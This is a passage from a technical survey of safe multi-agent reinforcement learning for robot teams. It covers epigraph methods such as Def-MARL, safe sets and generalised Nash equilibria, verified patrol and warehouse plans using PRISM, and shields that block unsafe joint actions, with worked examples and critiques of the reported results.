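| Take turns | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Creep | 10 | −3 | −3 |

The team's worst violation is the larger of the two robots' values, which gives these scores:

| z | Rush | Take turns | Creep | Best policy | Score at most 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Rush | No |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Take turns | No |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Take turns | Yes |
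| 12 | 2 | −1 | −2 | Creep | Yes |

The smallest ceiling that works is 6, so the robots should take turns. A ceiling of 12 is also safe, but it makes the team needlessly slow. The score subtracts z from the cost instead of multiplying anything by it, so a large z does not magnify the corrections during training.

### How each robot finds its own ceiling

Def-MARL trains one policy network for all values of z, the ceiling on task cost, by giving it z as an extra input. Each training run starts from a random state and a random z. As the team incurs task cost, z falls by the same amount. If z starts at 6 and the first step has a cost of 2, the remaining steps can have a total cost of at most 4.

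The robots still have to solve the outer problem during operation. Checking the cost ceiling would require the state of the whole team, which no single robot sees, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the robots can skip this check. Each robot finds the smallest z at which its own predicted worst violation is zero or less, and the team then uses the largest of these values.

In the example, robot 2 is safe even if the team rushes, so it accepts the lowest available z. Robot 1 needs a z just above 4, where taking turns begins to score better than rushing. If both use robot 1's z, they take turns. This z selects the same policy as the earlier answer of 6, but it is lower because the robots no longer check the cost ceiling. If the robots do not share their z values, robot 1 takes turns while robot 2 rushes, a combination the calculation does not cover.

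The proof assumes that no two values of z lead to the same task cost. This rules out ties in which a higher z could make a robot less safe. The example has only three policies, so many values of z share a cost and the assumption fails, but the robots still reach the right answer.

Each robot has a network that predicts its worst future violation from its own observations and messages from neighbours. At every step, the robot searches for z again, using a standard numerical method for finding where a function crosses zero. Robots that are out of contact don't need to exchange values because they don't appear in each other's observations.

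### Simulated teams

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks. In six of them, three small robots move around a square area with obstacles for 128 steps, or just under four seconds. In the other two tasks, two or four agents control the joints of running robots that must not hit a moving wall. The table shows the share of robots that stayed safe for a whole run in the six navigation tasks, with and without the exchange of z.

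| Task | Safe, no exchange | Task cost | Safe, with exchange | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach assigned goals | 97.9% | 0.196 | 96.9% | 0.214 |
| Cover a set of goals | 99.0% | 0.162 | 98.6% | 0.171 |
| Form a circle | 98.3% | 0.123 | 98.3% | 0.126 |
| Form a line | 98.6% | 0.117 | 98.3% | 0.121 |
| Pass a narrow corridor | 97.9% | 0.247 | 98.6% | 0.255 |
| Cover goals while staying connected | 97.9% | 0.324 | 99.0% | 0.339 |

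The exchange made little difference to safety in these small teams and raised the task cost by 2–9%, so Zhang and colleagues left it out of their main comparisons.

These percentages are shares of robots, not runs. Three training seeds with 32 starting positions each give 96 runs and 288 robots, so 97.9% means that about six robots broke a rule. Between two and six of the 96 runs contained a violation, depending on how many of those robots were in the same run.

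The baselines were MAPPO-Lagrangian with three multiplier settings and a method that subtracts a fixed penalty for violations, with three penalty weights. Zhang and colleagues left out MACPO because earlier work had found it similar to MAPPO-Lagrangian but much slower. They published the comparison as graphs, without exact figures for the baselines. Teams trained with low penalties or multipliers performed the tasks well but were often unsafe, while teams trained with high ones were safe but performed poorly. In the corridor, teams with low settings left one robot behind, and teams with high settings ignored the goals. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious baselines, performed the tasks much better, and used the same settings for every task.

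Training took about six hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, as it did for MAPPO-Lagrangian, while the penalty method took five. Memory limited training to 16 robots, because the network that predicts the team's task cost needs the state of every robot. The finished policies can control larger teams. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on eight robots and tested it on 512, in an area large enough to keep the same density. Exchanging z raised the share of robots that stayed safe from 99.5% to 99.9%, which reduced the number of unsafe robots per run from about 2.6 to 0.5. The exchange therefore matters more in large teams.

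### Why trained teams still break the rule

The two formulations are mathematically equivalent, but the equivalence only helps if training finds the best policy for every z and the robots predict their violations correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue only that training converges to a locally optimal policy, one that small changes cannot improve. They acknowledge that safety is not guaranteed when training is inexact, and that their framework does not account for noise, disturbances or communication delays.

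A safety margin makes up for some of the prediction error. In the tests, h jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at the boundary between safe and unsafe, and each robot looks for a z whose predicted worst violation is at most −0.4. The table shows how other margins performed when three robots had to form a line.

| Highest predicted violation allowed | Safe robots | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
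| −0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| −0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| −0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

The strictest margin removed all observed violations and raised the task cost by about a quarter. Even with no violations in 96 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The designer also needs a rough estimate of the highest possible task cost, because training draws z from a range that should include the right value. When Zhang and colleagues cut the top of this range to a quarter of its usual value, the share of safe robots in the goal-covering task fell from 99.0% to 93.8%. Doubling the top of the range left safety unchanged but increased the task cost from 0.162 to 0.228. For the running robots, they first had to train a team without safety constraints to find a suitable range.

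### Tests on real drones

Zhang and colleagues also tested Def-MARL on Crazyflie quadcopters, which are small research drones. They compared it with model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the drones to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. They used a centralised version, which planned for all the drones together, and a decentralised version, in which each drone planned alone and assumed the others would keep their current velocity.

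In the first task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. Each method had 16 attempts from random starting positions.

| Method | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% |
| Central planning | 0% |
| Central planning, with a goal assigned to each drone | 87.5% |
| Decentralised planning, with a goal assigned to each drone | 62.5% |

The central planner sent only the drone closest to the goals, a poor plan that small changes could not improve. Assigning goals in advance mostly fixed this. Def-MARL's drones learned to go through one at a time without assigned goals. They also succeeded in all nine attempts with seven drones in the same space.

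In the second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close to it or to each other. With Def-MARL, the drones waited on opposite sides of the obstacles and took turns watching. They lost sight of the target for 86 steps on average, compared with 206 for central planning and 251 for decentralised planning. All 16 runs were safe with Def-MARL and with central planning, but only seven with decentralised planning. A run counted as unsafe if a drone entered a safety zone larger than the drone itself.

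With 16 safe runs out of 16, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also leaves out other learning methods, which Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation. Each drone's policy received only local information, but a single laptop ran all the policies, so the tests did not include the delays and lost messages of a fully distributed team.

### Later epigraph methods

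In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that Def-MARL's random values of z add noise to training, and that its search for z at every step takes time a fast robot may not have. Their method, EPI, calculates z during training. One network predicts the task cost and another predicts the worst violation. If the predicted violation is zero or less, the smallest valid z is the predicted task cost. The finished policy doesn't need z as an input, so the robots don't have to search for it in operation.

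EPI had nearly the lowest task cost and violation rate in every simulated task, while an adapted version of Def-MARL often got stuck on poor policies. The comparison may favour EPI, because Wang and colleagues designed it for the irregular intervals between decisions that these tasks allowed. When they deliberately set z too low, there were many more violations and task cost fell only slightly. Setting it too high reduced violations but raised task cost.

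*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) applies epigraph training to a team of one human operator and one surgical robot. It searches for z between −450 and 300 and, like Def-MARL, adds a safety margin to allow for errors in the learned predictions.

### Staying where the team can remain safe

Sometimes no policy can prevent a violation. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is heading straight for a wall 1.5 metres away, it has not hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time. A controlled invariant set excludes such states, because it contains only safe states from which the agents can stay in the set for ever.

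*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) presents a method that finds such a set while the agents learn their task. Each agent has a safety policy, trained to keep the team as far from violations as possible regardless of reward, and a task policy, trained to earn reward.

The algorithm first calculates the worst future violation from every state under the current safety policies. States with no future violation form the current safe set. It then improves the safety policies one agent at a time, which can enlarge the set but never shrinks it. Inside the set, each agent's task policy may use only actions that, combined with the other agents' current actions, keep the team in the set. Outside it, the agents follow their safety policies.

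If the team starts inside the set, it stays there, because every permitted joint action leads back into it. Li and Azizan also prove that each agent always has at least one permitted action, so an update by one agent cannot leave another without a safe option. Even before training finishes, the task policy is therefore safe from every state in the set found so far.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

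Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the joint policy meets the shared safety requirement, and no agent can increase the team's reward by changing only its own policy unless the change breaks that requirement. An ordinary Nash equilibrium has no shared requirement.

Such an equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy. Suppose two robots carry a long load past a pillar and both plan to go left, although going right would be shorter. If only one switches, they drop the load. Neither can safely improve the plan alone, so the team keeps taking the longer route.

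The safe set can be smaller than necessary for the same reason. If both robots plan to walk straight into the pillar, and the load falls when only one of them turns, neither safety policy can improve on its own. The algorithm may then leave this state out of the set, even though the robots could avoid the pillar by turning together. The result depends on the initial policies and the order of the updates. The set may also be empty, in which case the agents pursue only safety and the method gives no guarantee about violations.

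The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, exact calculations, and agents that see the full state. Updating one agent at a time avoids comparing every joint action, so the work at each state grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But the algorithm still has to visit every state, so state explosion limits it to small teams.

Li and Azizan extend the results to random outcomes by requiring safety after every outcome with positive probability. This is a much stronger requirement than keeping violations low on average, but it can exclude many useful states from the safe set. If brakes can fail with any probability, however small, the safe set cannot contain a state in which a brake failure would lead to a collision.

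### The neural version

For robots with continuous movements, Li and Azizan's MADAC algorithm replaces the exact calculations with neural networks. It uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the task policies within the safe set. When an action is comfortably safe, the predicted safety value is positive and the multiplier can fall, which avoids the problem with zero limits described earlier.

Li and Azizan acknowledge that the neural version loses the strict guarantee. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) describes the same problem for a single agent. Choosing only actions that lead back into the safe set keeps the agent safe by induction, but a learned approximation of those actions does not guarantee safety by itself.

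Li and Azizan tested MADAC on three simulated walking robots, with two to four agents controlling the joints of each. The robots had to stay upright and either keep below a speed limit or avoid walls. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on all three robots. It had fewer violations than MAPPO-Lagrangian on two of them and about as many on the third, a two-legged runner. On that runner, MADAC broke the speed limit heavily early in training before it learned to slow down, so it lacked the protection that the exact algorithm provides during training.

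Part of MADAC's advantage in reward may come from the learning algorithm it builds on, HASAC. On the four-legged robot, HASAC earned far more reward than HAPPO, and neither method has safety constraints. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian use training methods closer to HAPPO's. As in most of Gu and colleagues' tests, the agents were parts of one body, not separate robots that could collide.

In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) enforce safety with a fixed controller instead of a learned one. A trained policy gives each robot a nearby point to aim for, and the controller, calculated from known equations of motion, removes any part of the movement that would break a safety constraint. The required distance between two robots includes room to brake. If the gap between them is closing at 2 metres per second and each can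 brake at 1 metre per second squared, the controller allows 1 metre for braking plus a fixed margin, which is enough only if both robots brake.

Guo and colleagues trained three robots among three obstacles, then tested the policy with up to 21 robots or obstacles. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the controller keeps every robot safe at every step. However, they report "almost perfect" safety rates in the larger tests, so the simulations presumably did not always meet those assumptions.

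## Patrol and warehouse robots that verify a plan before learning

Guo and colleagues let robots learn where to go and left safety to a fixed controller. Engineers can instead use a model checker to find a plan that meets the safety requirements, then have the robots learn how to carry it out. A plan that only covers which robot visits which room is much easier to check than the robots' detailed movements because it has far fewer states.

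*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of this kind for robot patrols, called assured multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022) extended it to larger teams, neural networks and changing surroundings. Both build on earlier work by George Mason and colleagues on single agents. Another group published a different method under the same name in 2021.

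### Planning a patrol of a nuclear plant

In the first test, two simulated robots patrol six rooms of a nuclear power plant. Together they must visit every room at least three times. They must also avoid draining their batteries, because people would have to enter the plant to recover a stranded robot. Room 4 is highly radioactive, and the risk of damage on each visit depends on the route.

| Way in | Way out | Time exposed | Risk of damage |
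|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway A | Hallway A | 30 seconds | 3% |
| Hallway A | Hallway D | 34 seconds | 4% |
| Hallway D | Hallway A | 34 seconds | 4% |
| Hallway D | Hallway D | 46 seconds | 7% |

The total risk must not exceed 20%. The risk of three visits in and out through hallway A totals 9%, but for hallway D it totals 21%, which is over the limit. By the union bound, the chance of damage is no higher than the total risk.

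The engineer first builds an abstract model in which each room is a single state, regardless of where the robot is in it. The model also counts the visits to each room, from zero to three. It leaves out time and the details of travel, and calculates each move's battery use from the worst-case distance. Two robots and six rooms give at most 6 × 6 × 4^6 = 147,456 combinations of positions and visit counts, which a model checker can handle easily. However, this number also grows rapidly with the size of the task. Riley's largest patrol has three robots and eleven places to visit, for which the same encoding would allow up to 5.6 billion combinations.

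Next, the engineer writes the requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which resembles rPATL but has no coalitions:

- P≥0.80 [F finished]: the robots complete all their visits with probability at least 80%.
- R≥0.35 [F finished]: at least 35% of the battery charge is left at the end.
- R≤0.20 [F finished]: the total risk is at most 20%.

The last requirement is an expected-cost constraint on the plan. The battery requirement only needs to constrain the charge at the end of the patrol, because the charge never rises along the way.

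The model checker PRISM then searches for a plan that meets the requirements and keeps battery use and risk as low as possible. These two aims can conflict, so there may be several plans whose battery use can't be cut without adding risk, and the engineer chooses among them. If PRISM finds no acceptable plan, the engineer has to change the model or the requirements, or decide not to deploy the team.

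The result is a list of moves, such as robot 2 going from room 2 to room 0. In the model code that Riley and colleagues print, every move always succeeds. If this is true of the whole model, a complete plan finishes with probability 1, and the 80% requirement has no effect.

Finally, the robots learn in a more detailed simulator, using only moves that the plan allows. Under the plan in this test, each robot had two rooms of its own, and the robots shared two more. They used Q-learning, in which each robot keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each state. The reward for reaching a room grew with the time since the last visit, and the robots earned a bonus for using little battery.

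### What the robots learned

Without a plan, the two robots needed more than 150 training episodes before they completed the patrol consistently. Their final policy had a total risk of 9%, the lowest possible, but it broke the battery requirement. With the plan, they learned faster, never exceeded the risk limit, and soon kept their batteries above the minimum, although they took more risk than necessary.

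Riley repeated the comparison on a patrol with eight places to visit, two of them radioactive, and a risk limit of 10%. Over five training runs of 300 episodes each, the robots with a plan kept their total risk at about 7% throughout. The risk for robots without a plan repeatedly exceeded the limit, even late in training, although they lost reward whenever radiation damaged them. The plan slowed learning at first. Robots that followed it had less battery left than the others until about episode 200, but more by the end.

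On another map, with a risk limit of 20%, Riley combined the plan with three learning methods. Independent Q-learning ignores the other robot's choices, Team-Q learns the value of joint actions, and WoLF-PHC learns a probability for each action.

| Learning method | Battery left, both robots added together | Final risk | Last episode in which a battery ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 64% | 15% | 130 |
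| Team-Q | 51% | 10% | 60 |
| WoLF-PHC | 68% | 11% | 100 |

All three methods stayed below the risk limit during training, so the engineer can choose among them on other criteria. Team-Q was the first to stop draining batteries, while WoLF-PHC saved the most charge in the end.

PRISM can also divide work sensibly among robots that differ. Riley tested a team of two light robots and a heavier one with better radiation protection. Under the plan, the heavy robot made short trips, almost all to radioactive places, and the light ones made the longer trips. After the first 20 episodes, the robots consistently completed their patrols without draining a battery.

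In these patrols, the robots mainly learned which place to visit next, and the plan had already largely settled that. Three robots controlled by neural networks had more to learn in a test where they had to steer through a building using laser sensors. They had to collect at least six of nine flags while keeping their total risk of detection by cameras below 30%. PRISM found a plan for seven flags, and the robots eventually learned to collect all seven without ever exceeding the risk limit. They could not have learned to collect the other two because the plan excluded them.

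### What the plan leaves open

Batteries ran out during training even though the robots were following verified plans. Riley and colleagues had listed battery charge as a safety requirement in 2021, but Riley's thesis treats it as a task requirement, which the robots are guaranteed to meet only after learning has converged. The plan's battery calculation assumes that the robots make the planned moves, but a robot still learning may go back and forth between permitted rooms.

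The risk limit has a similar weakness. Removing forbidden moves from a robot's options doesn't limit how often it makes the permitted ones. If it may enter the radioactive room through hallway A at a risk of 3%, seven visits would bring the total to 21%, above the 20% limit. To prevent this, the restriction on the robots has to count visits, as the abstract model does. In the test with three different robots, the total risk stayed below the limit, but the plan did not fix it at a single value, and it mostly varied between 8% and 15% during training.

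The plan also does not prevent the robots from colliding. The model leaves out time and movement along the hallways, so it cannot represent two robots meeting in one. The requirements limit the team's total radiation exposure, and another part of the system has to keep the robots apart.

### Deriving the abstraction automatically

An engineer who builds an abstract model by hand may leave out something important. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) describes an algorithm that derives the model instead. This is the other method called assured multi-agent reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, three robots collect six flags in a building with cameras and then head for a goal area. The detailed game has about 820 million states with three robots and about 15,000 with one.

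The designer first labels each state with relevant facts, such as which room each robot is in and which flags the team has collected. The algorithm groups states that have the same labels. It then looks for a group with two states where the robots can reach another group with a certain probability from one state but not from the other. The robots may take several steps, as long as they stay in the first group until they cross over. The algorithm splits any group with this mismatch and repeats the search until it finds no more.

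Suppose a room has only one door, on its north side. The whole room can stay in one group, because a robot anywhere inside can reach the door. If a wall divides the room in two, a robot in the southern half can no longer get out, so the algorithm puts the two halves in separate groups.

El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that the resulting abstract game has the same properties as the detailed one, provided they do not refer to single steps or deadlines. For example, a guarantee that robot 1's probability of eventually being caught is below 15% carries over, but a limit on its probability of being caught within ten steps does not, because one abstract move may represent any number of real steps.

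The designer still has to choose the right labels, and the algorithm needs the detailed game as input, including the transitions that a learner would normally discover by trial and error. El Mqirmi and colleagues leave a more efficient version of the procedure to future work.

The strict version of the proof requires robots that change rooms in the same planned move to do so simultaneously. This would make learning difficult, so during training each robot may finish its part separately. This relaxed rule preserves all the same properties of individual robots, but fewer properties of the team. Suppose the plan has robot A leave a corridor as robot B enters. If B enters first, both are briefly inside. To prevent this, the designer can give "both in the corridor" its own team-wide label. The relaxed rule then forbids the overlap, because the team-wide labels during a planned move must match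 those at either its start or its end.

### Checking a thousand plans for three robots

El Mqirmi and colleagues searched for a safe plan by generating 1,000 joint policies for the abstract game and checking each with Storm, another model checker. Only one met all the requirements. Riley's method instead uses PRISM to calculate the best plans directly.

They checked the safety requirements using each camera's highest detection probability, and the performance requirements using its lowest. For example, one camera has an 18% chance of detecting a robot that crosses in full view and a 6% chance of detecting one that stays hidden. They then trained neural networks to carry out the plan and tested the finished policies 10,000 times in each of five training runs.

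| Quantity | Requirement | Verified plan | Trained robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 caught | below 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot 2 caught | below 30% | 29.7% | 11.8% |
| Robot 3 caught | below 30% | 17.6% | 5.2% |
| All three reach the goal | at least 80% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| Team's expected reward | at least 7 | 7.80 | 7.70 |

The trained robots were caught much less often than in the worst case, which suggests that they learned to stay hidden. Another requirement caps the probability of all three robots being caught at 15%. The team met this requirement easily because robot 1 was never caught, but at least one robot failed to reach the goal in about 16% of runs.

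During training, a shield blocked any action that the plan did not allow and subtracted 1 from the robot's reward. Without the shield, the robots broke the plan in 61% of training episodes. A robot could break the plan without getting caught, so this figure is not an accident rate. Policies trained with and without the shield performed about equally well, earning 7.70 and 7.55 points respectively, so the shield helped mainly during training.

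El Mqirmi and colleagues switch the shield off after training, because the robots should by then have learned to avoid forbidden actions. Without the shield, the proof about the plan covers the networks only if they follow the plan in every situation. El Mqirmi and colleagues suggest that the networks may not do so, because robots were rarely caught in training and their teammates had little practice at continuing without them.

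### Warehouse robots that also learn under a cost limit

In both methods described so far, safety comes from the verified plan, and the learning algorithm has no cost limit. Liu and Li combine verification with a cost limit for warehouse robots that move goods and can collide, block each other or cause congestion.

The system first builds a Markov game model of the robots in operation. PRISM-games then checks whether the model meets the safety and task requirements. If a requirement fails, PRISM-games produces a counterexample, which the system uses to refine the model. The system repeats the check until all requirements hold or no further refinement is possible.

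One kind of refinement splits a state that is too coarse. For example, a model might treat an aisle as a single place and count any two robots there as a collision. Dividing the aisle into north and south halves shows that two robots can be there safely, one in each half. The other kind removes unsafe states or actions. Removing an action works if the robots' controllers also stop using it, but deleting a collision state from the model does not prevent the collision in the warehouse.

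In the last stage, the verified model guides constrained policy optimisation, which enforces an expected-cost limit in much the same way as MACPO.

Liu and Li write that the verification stage guarantees safe behaviour before training, and that the training stage then produces an "optimized safety policy". A model checker can establish that behaviour is acceptable, but the team still needs to learn which acceptable behaviour works well. Liu and Li describe the gain from training cautiously, as "a certain degree of optimization".

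### What Liu and Li verified

Liu and Li report the results of three checks, all for two robots acting as a team.

| Question for PRISM-games | Result |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨player1, player2⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F reach_target] | 1 |
| ⟨⟨player1, player2⟩⟩ Rmin=? [C] | 0 |
| ⟨⟨player1, player2⟩⟩ Pmin=? [F safe] | 1 |

The last question is the one about safety, but it uses F, which means "eventually". Two robots that collide and later return to a safe state satisfy the property. If the robots start in a safe state, the property is true immediately, whatever happens afterwards. Unless the label "safe" describes a whole run instead of a single moment, the result does not rule out collisions. Ruling them out would require the property G safe, which means that the robots are safe at every step.

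The first two results could also come from different strategies. PRISM-games found that the robots can reach the target with certainty and that they can keep an accumulated total, presumably a cost, at zero. Robots that stand still might keep the total at zero without ever reaching the target. The single query `Pmax=? [safe U reach_target]` would avoid both problems, because it gives the highest probability of reaching the target without leaving the safe states on the way.

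### Whether verification made the warehouse safer

After training, Liu and Li compared their method with three others: SEAC, in which agents share experience; SNAC, in which they share a network; and IAC, in which they learn independently.

| Training steps | Liu and Li | SEAC | SNAC | IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| 20 million | 2 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| 40 million | 1 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
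| 50 million | 0 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 80 million | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

These numbers appear to count unsafe events such as collisions, since Liu and Li conclude that their policy is safer. It is unclear whether the numbers cover one episode, a series of tests or a whole training period. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the numbers themselves, and a count of zero cannot be converted into a collision rate.

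If the numbers count unsafe events, the first row casts doubt on the claim that verification guarantees safety before training. A complete guarantee would have kept the count at zero from the start, but it was 3 after 10 million steps and reached zero only after 50 million. Either the verified model allowed the unsafe events, or the robots deviated from it.

The three baselines learn from reward alone. Liu and Li ran their tests in RWARE, a warehouse simulator. According to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RWARE's default settings reward a robot only for delivering a requested shelf and don't directly penalize it for breaking safety rules. If Liu and Li used this default, little in the baselines' training discouraged conflicts, except that conflicts delay deliveries.

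The results therefore support the claim that the whole system is safer than ordinary reward learning, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from verification and how much from the cost limit. Separating the two effects would require two more teams: one trained under the cost limit without a verified model, for example with MACPO, and one trained on reward alone within the verified model. If the first team did as well as the full system, verification would have added no measurable benefit.

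### When the model omits a hazard

If radiation leaks into room 2 of the nuclear plant and the model doesn't include it, the verified plan still sends robots there three times. The plan may even make matters worse by preventing the robots from learning a safer route. Riley acknowledges that an inaccurate model invalidates the guarantees and that the resulting plan may stop robots from reaching their goals or allow them to act recklessly. An incorrect number can have the same effect. If each visit through hallway A carried a risk of 8% instead of 3%, three visits would add up to 24%, above the limit.

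The proof by El Mqirmi and colleagues connects the abstract game to the detailed game, but it does not show that either game matches the building. If the detailed game omits a camera, so does the abstract one. Their plan also has little margin for error, since robot 2's worst-case probability of being caught is 29.7% and the limit is 30%. A slightly more sensitive camera could break the guarantee, although the trained robot was caught far less often in the tests.

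Liu and Li's refinement can't discover a hazard missing from the model either, because the counterexamples come from the model. If the model doesn't include a wet patch on the warehouse floor, no counterexample will include a robot slipping on it. But the cost limit may help if robots slip during training and the cost function counts this. They will then learn to avoid the patch, provided that the verified model leaves them another route. This protection begins only after accidents have happened in training, and it limits their average cost instead of ruling them out.

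### Updating the plan when conditions change

Riley's thesis offers two ways to correct a plan. In the first, an engineer notices that the model is wrong and corrects it, and PRISM finds a new plan. Restarting training would waste what the robots had already learned, so a program compares the old and new plans and keeps the learned values for areas that the change does not affect. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, the engineer updated the model's connections between rooms A and C and rooms C and E. Most of what the robots kept was about rooms B, E and F. Riley reports that this shortened learning significantly. The technique works only with tables of values, because they store what a robot has learned about each state separately.

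In the second, called adaptive constraints, the robots watch for changes while they learn. The system follows a cycle of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, and uses formal verification to produce new constraints. It can start with incomplete knowledge of the risks, goals and connections between rooms. Riley's preliminary tests included parts of a building that were missing from the initial model.

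This only works if the robots can detect what has changed. For example, a robot needs a radiation sensor, not just a camera, to discover the leak in room 2. Riley makes the guarantee conditional on accurate monitoring and enough time to learn. It is therefore weaker than the original guarantee, which covers risk from the first training episode if the model is correct. With adaptive constraints, the robots follow the old plan until one of them detects the hazard. If its sensor only works at close range, that robot has to enter room 2 to detect the leak.

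## Shields that block a team's unsafe actions

El Mqirmi and colleagues used a shield to keep their robots to a verified plan. A shield can also enforce a safety property directly, by replacing any action that could lead to a violation just before the agents carry it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for single learning agents, and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended it to teams.

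Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing a shield either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it corrects unsafe choices. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use the second arrangement. At each step, the agents propose a joint action, and the shield either passes it on or substitutes a safe one. Any agent whose action the shield changed receives a penalty, which helps it learn to avoid such proposals. The shield works with any learning algorithm and stays in place after training.

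### From a safety property to a set of allowed actions

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the method with two robots in a corridor of six cells. Each robot can move left, move right or stay. The safety property forbids the robots from sharing a cell. It also forbids neighbouring robots from swapping places, which the two-robot model in PRISM-games did not account for.

A program first translates the property into an automaton. This property needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violated". Other properties need more states. For example, if a robot must stand still for one step after it picks up a load, the automaton needs a third state for "must stand still now".

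The engineer supplies a second automaton, a coarse model of how actions change the surroundings. In the corridor, it records only the distance between the robots, which reduces 36 combinations of positions to 11 distances. The program combines the two automata into a safety game. In each round, the environment produces an observation and the team responds with a joint action. The team loses if it ever reaches a violation.

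To solve the game, the program starts with the set W_0 of all states without a violation and repeatedly deletes states:

W_(k+1) = {s in W_k : for every possible observation, some joint action leads to a state in W_k}.

When a round deletes no states, the remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows exactly the joint actions that keep the team inside it.

In the original corridor, the robots can always stay where they are, so the program only has to delete the violations. It has more to delete when robots can't stop at once. Suppose a heavy robot A drives towards a light robot B, and neither can reverse. At each step, A moves as many cells as its current speed (0, 1 or 2) and can then change its speed by one. B either waits or moves one cell towards A. With zero to four free cells between them and three possible speeds for A, there are 5 × 3 = 15 states.

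| A's speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells | 4 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | Deleted in round 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Deleted in round 1 | Deleted in round 1 | Deleted in round 2 | Safe | Safe |

Round 1 deletes the three states in which A's speed exceeds the number of free cells, because A will hit B at the next step even if B waits. Round 2 deletes the state with two free cells and speed 2. From there, A uses both cells and can only slow to speed 1, so it ends up with no free cells and speed 1, a state that round 1 deleted. Round 3 deletes nothing. With three free cells and speed 2, for example, A can slow to speed 1 with one cell left and then stop.

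Now suppose there are four free cells and A's speed is 1. A may speed up if B waits, and B may advance if A keeps its speed. If A speeds up while B advances, two free cells remain and A's speed is 2, so the shield blocks this combination, even though the crash would not come until two steps later.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield also changes the actions of as few agents as possible. In this example, it would keep A from speeding up or make B wait, but not both.

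A shielded team that starts in the winning region stays there, no matter how poorly it has learned. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) limits its guarantee to teams that start in this region, because no strategy can ensure safety from any other state.

### What the model must contain

A shield needs much less information than a planner, so it can be practical even when nobody has a good model, which is when learning is most useful. The shield's model must include everything that can happen and affects safety, but it can leave out the rewards and, if the guarantee covers every run, the probabilities. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images could be enough to build a shield for search-and-rescue robots, which would still have to learn the details of the terrain.

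As with any verification, the guarantee fails if the model leaves out a relevant event, such as robot A's brakes failing. But adding that event can make the shield useless. If the brakes can fail at every step, the deletion removes every state in which A is moving, so the shield never lets A start moving.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build shields that can change when an assumption turns out to be false. In their example, a controller must pump water out of a mine when the level is high, but must not pump when methane is present. The original shield is built on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, and its behaviour is undefined if they do. Repair begins only after a monitor detects that the assumption has failed and pauses the agent. A program then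 weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If no controller can meet all the requirements under the new assumption, the program weakens the requirements too, so the new shield may guarantee less than the old one.

A shield can also permit a limited amount of risk. Goodall and colleagues describe a shield with a risk budget, which does require transition probabilities. The program first calculates, for each state, the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a violation. Suppose the remaining budget is 5%, and an action leads with probability 0.1 to a state whose lowest achievable risk is 30%, and otherwise to a state with no risk. The action's risk is 3%, so the shield allows it, leaving 2%. The new budget is 32% in the risky state and 2% in the other, which still averages 5% when weighted by probability.

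*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on a single agent on slippery ground near lava. Both shields let through a few violations. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### One central shield or several regional ones

A central shield covers the joint state of the whole team, so state explosion limits it to small teams. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also introduced factored shields, each covering one part of the space and whichever agents are in it. With two robots, a shield covering a 3 × 3 block has to consider at most 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of positions, counting "outside" as a tenth position, regardless of the size of the rest of the map.

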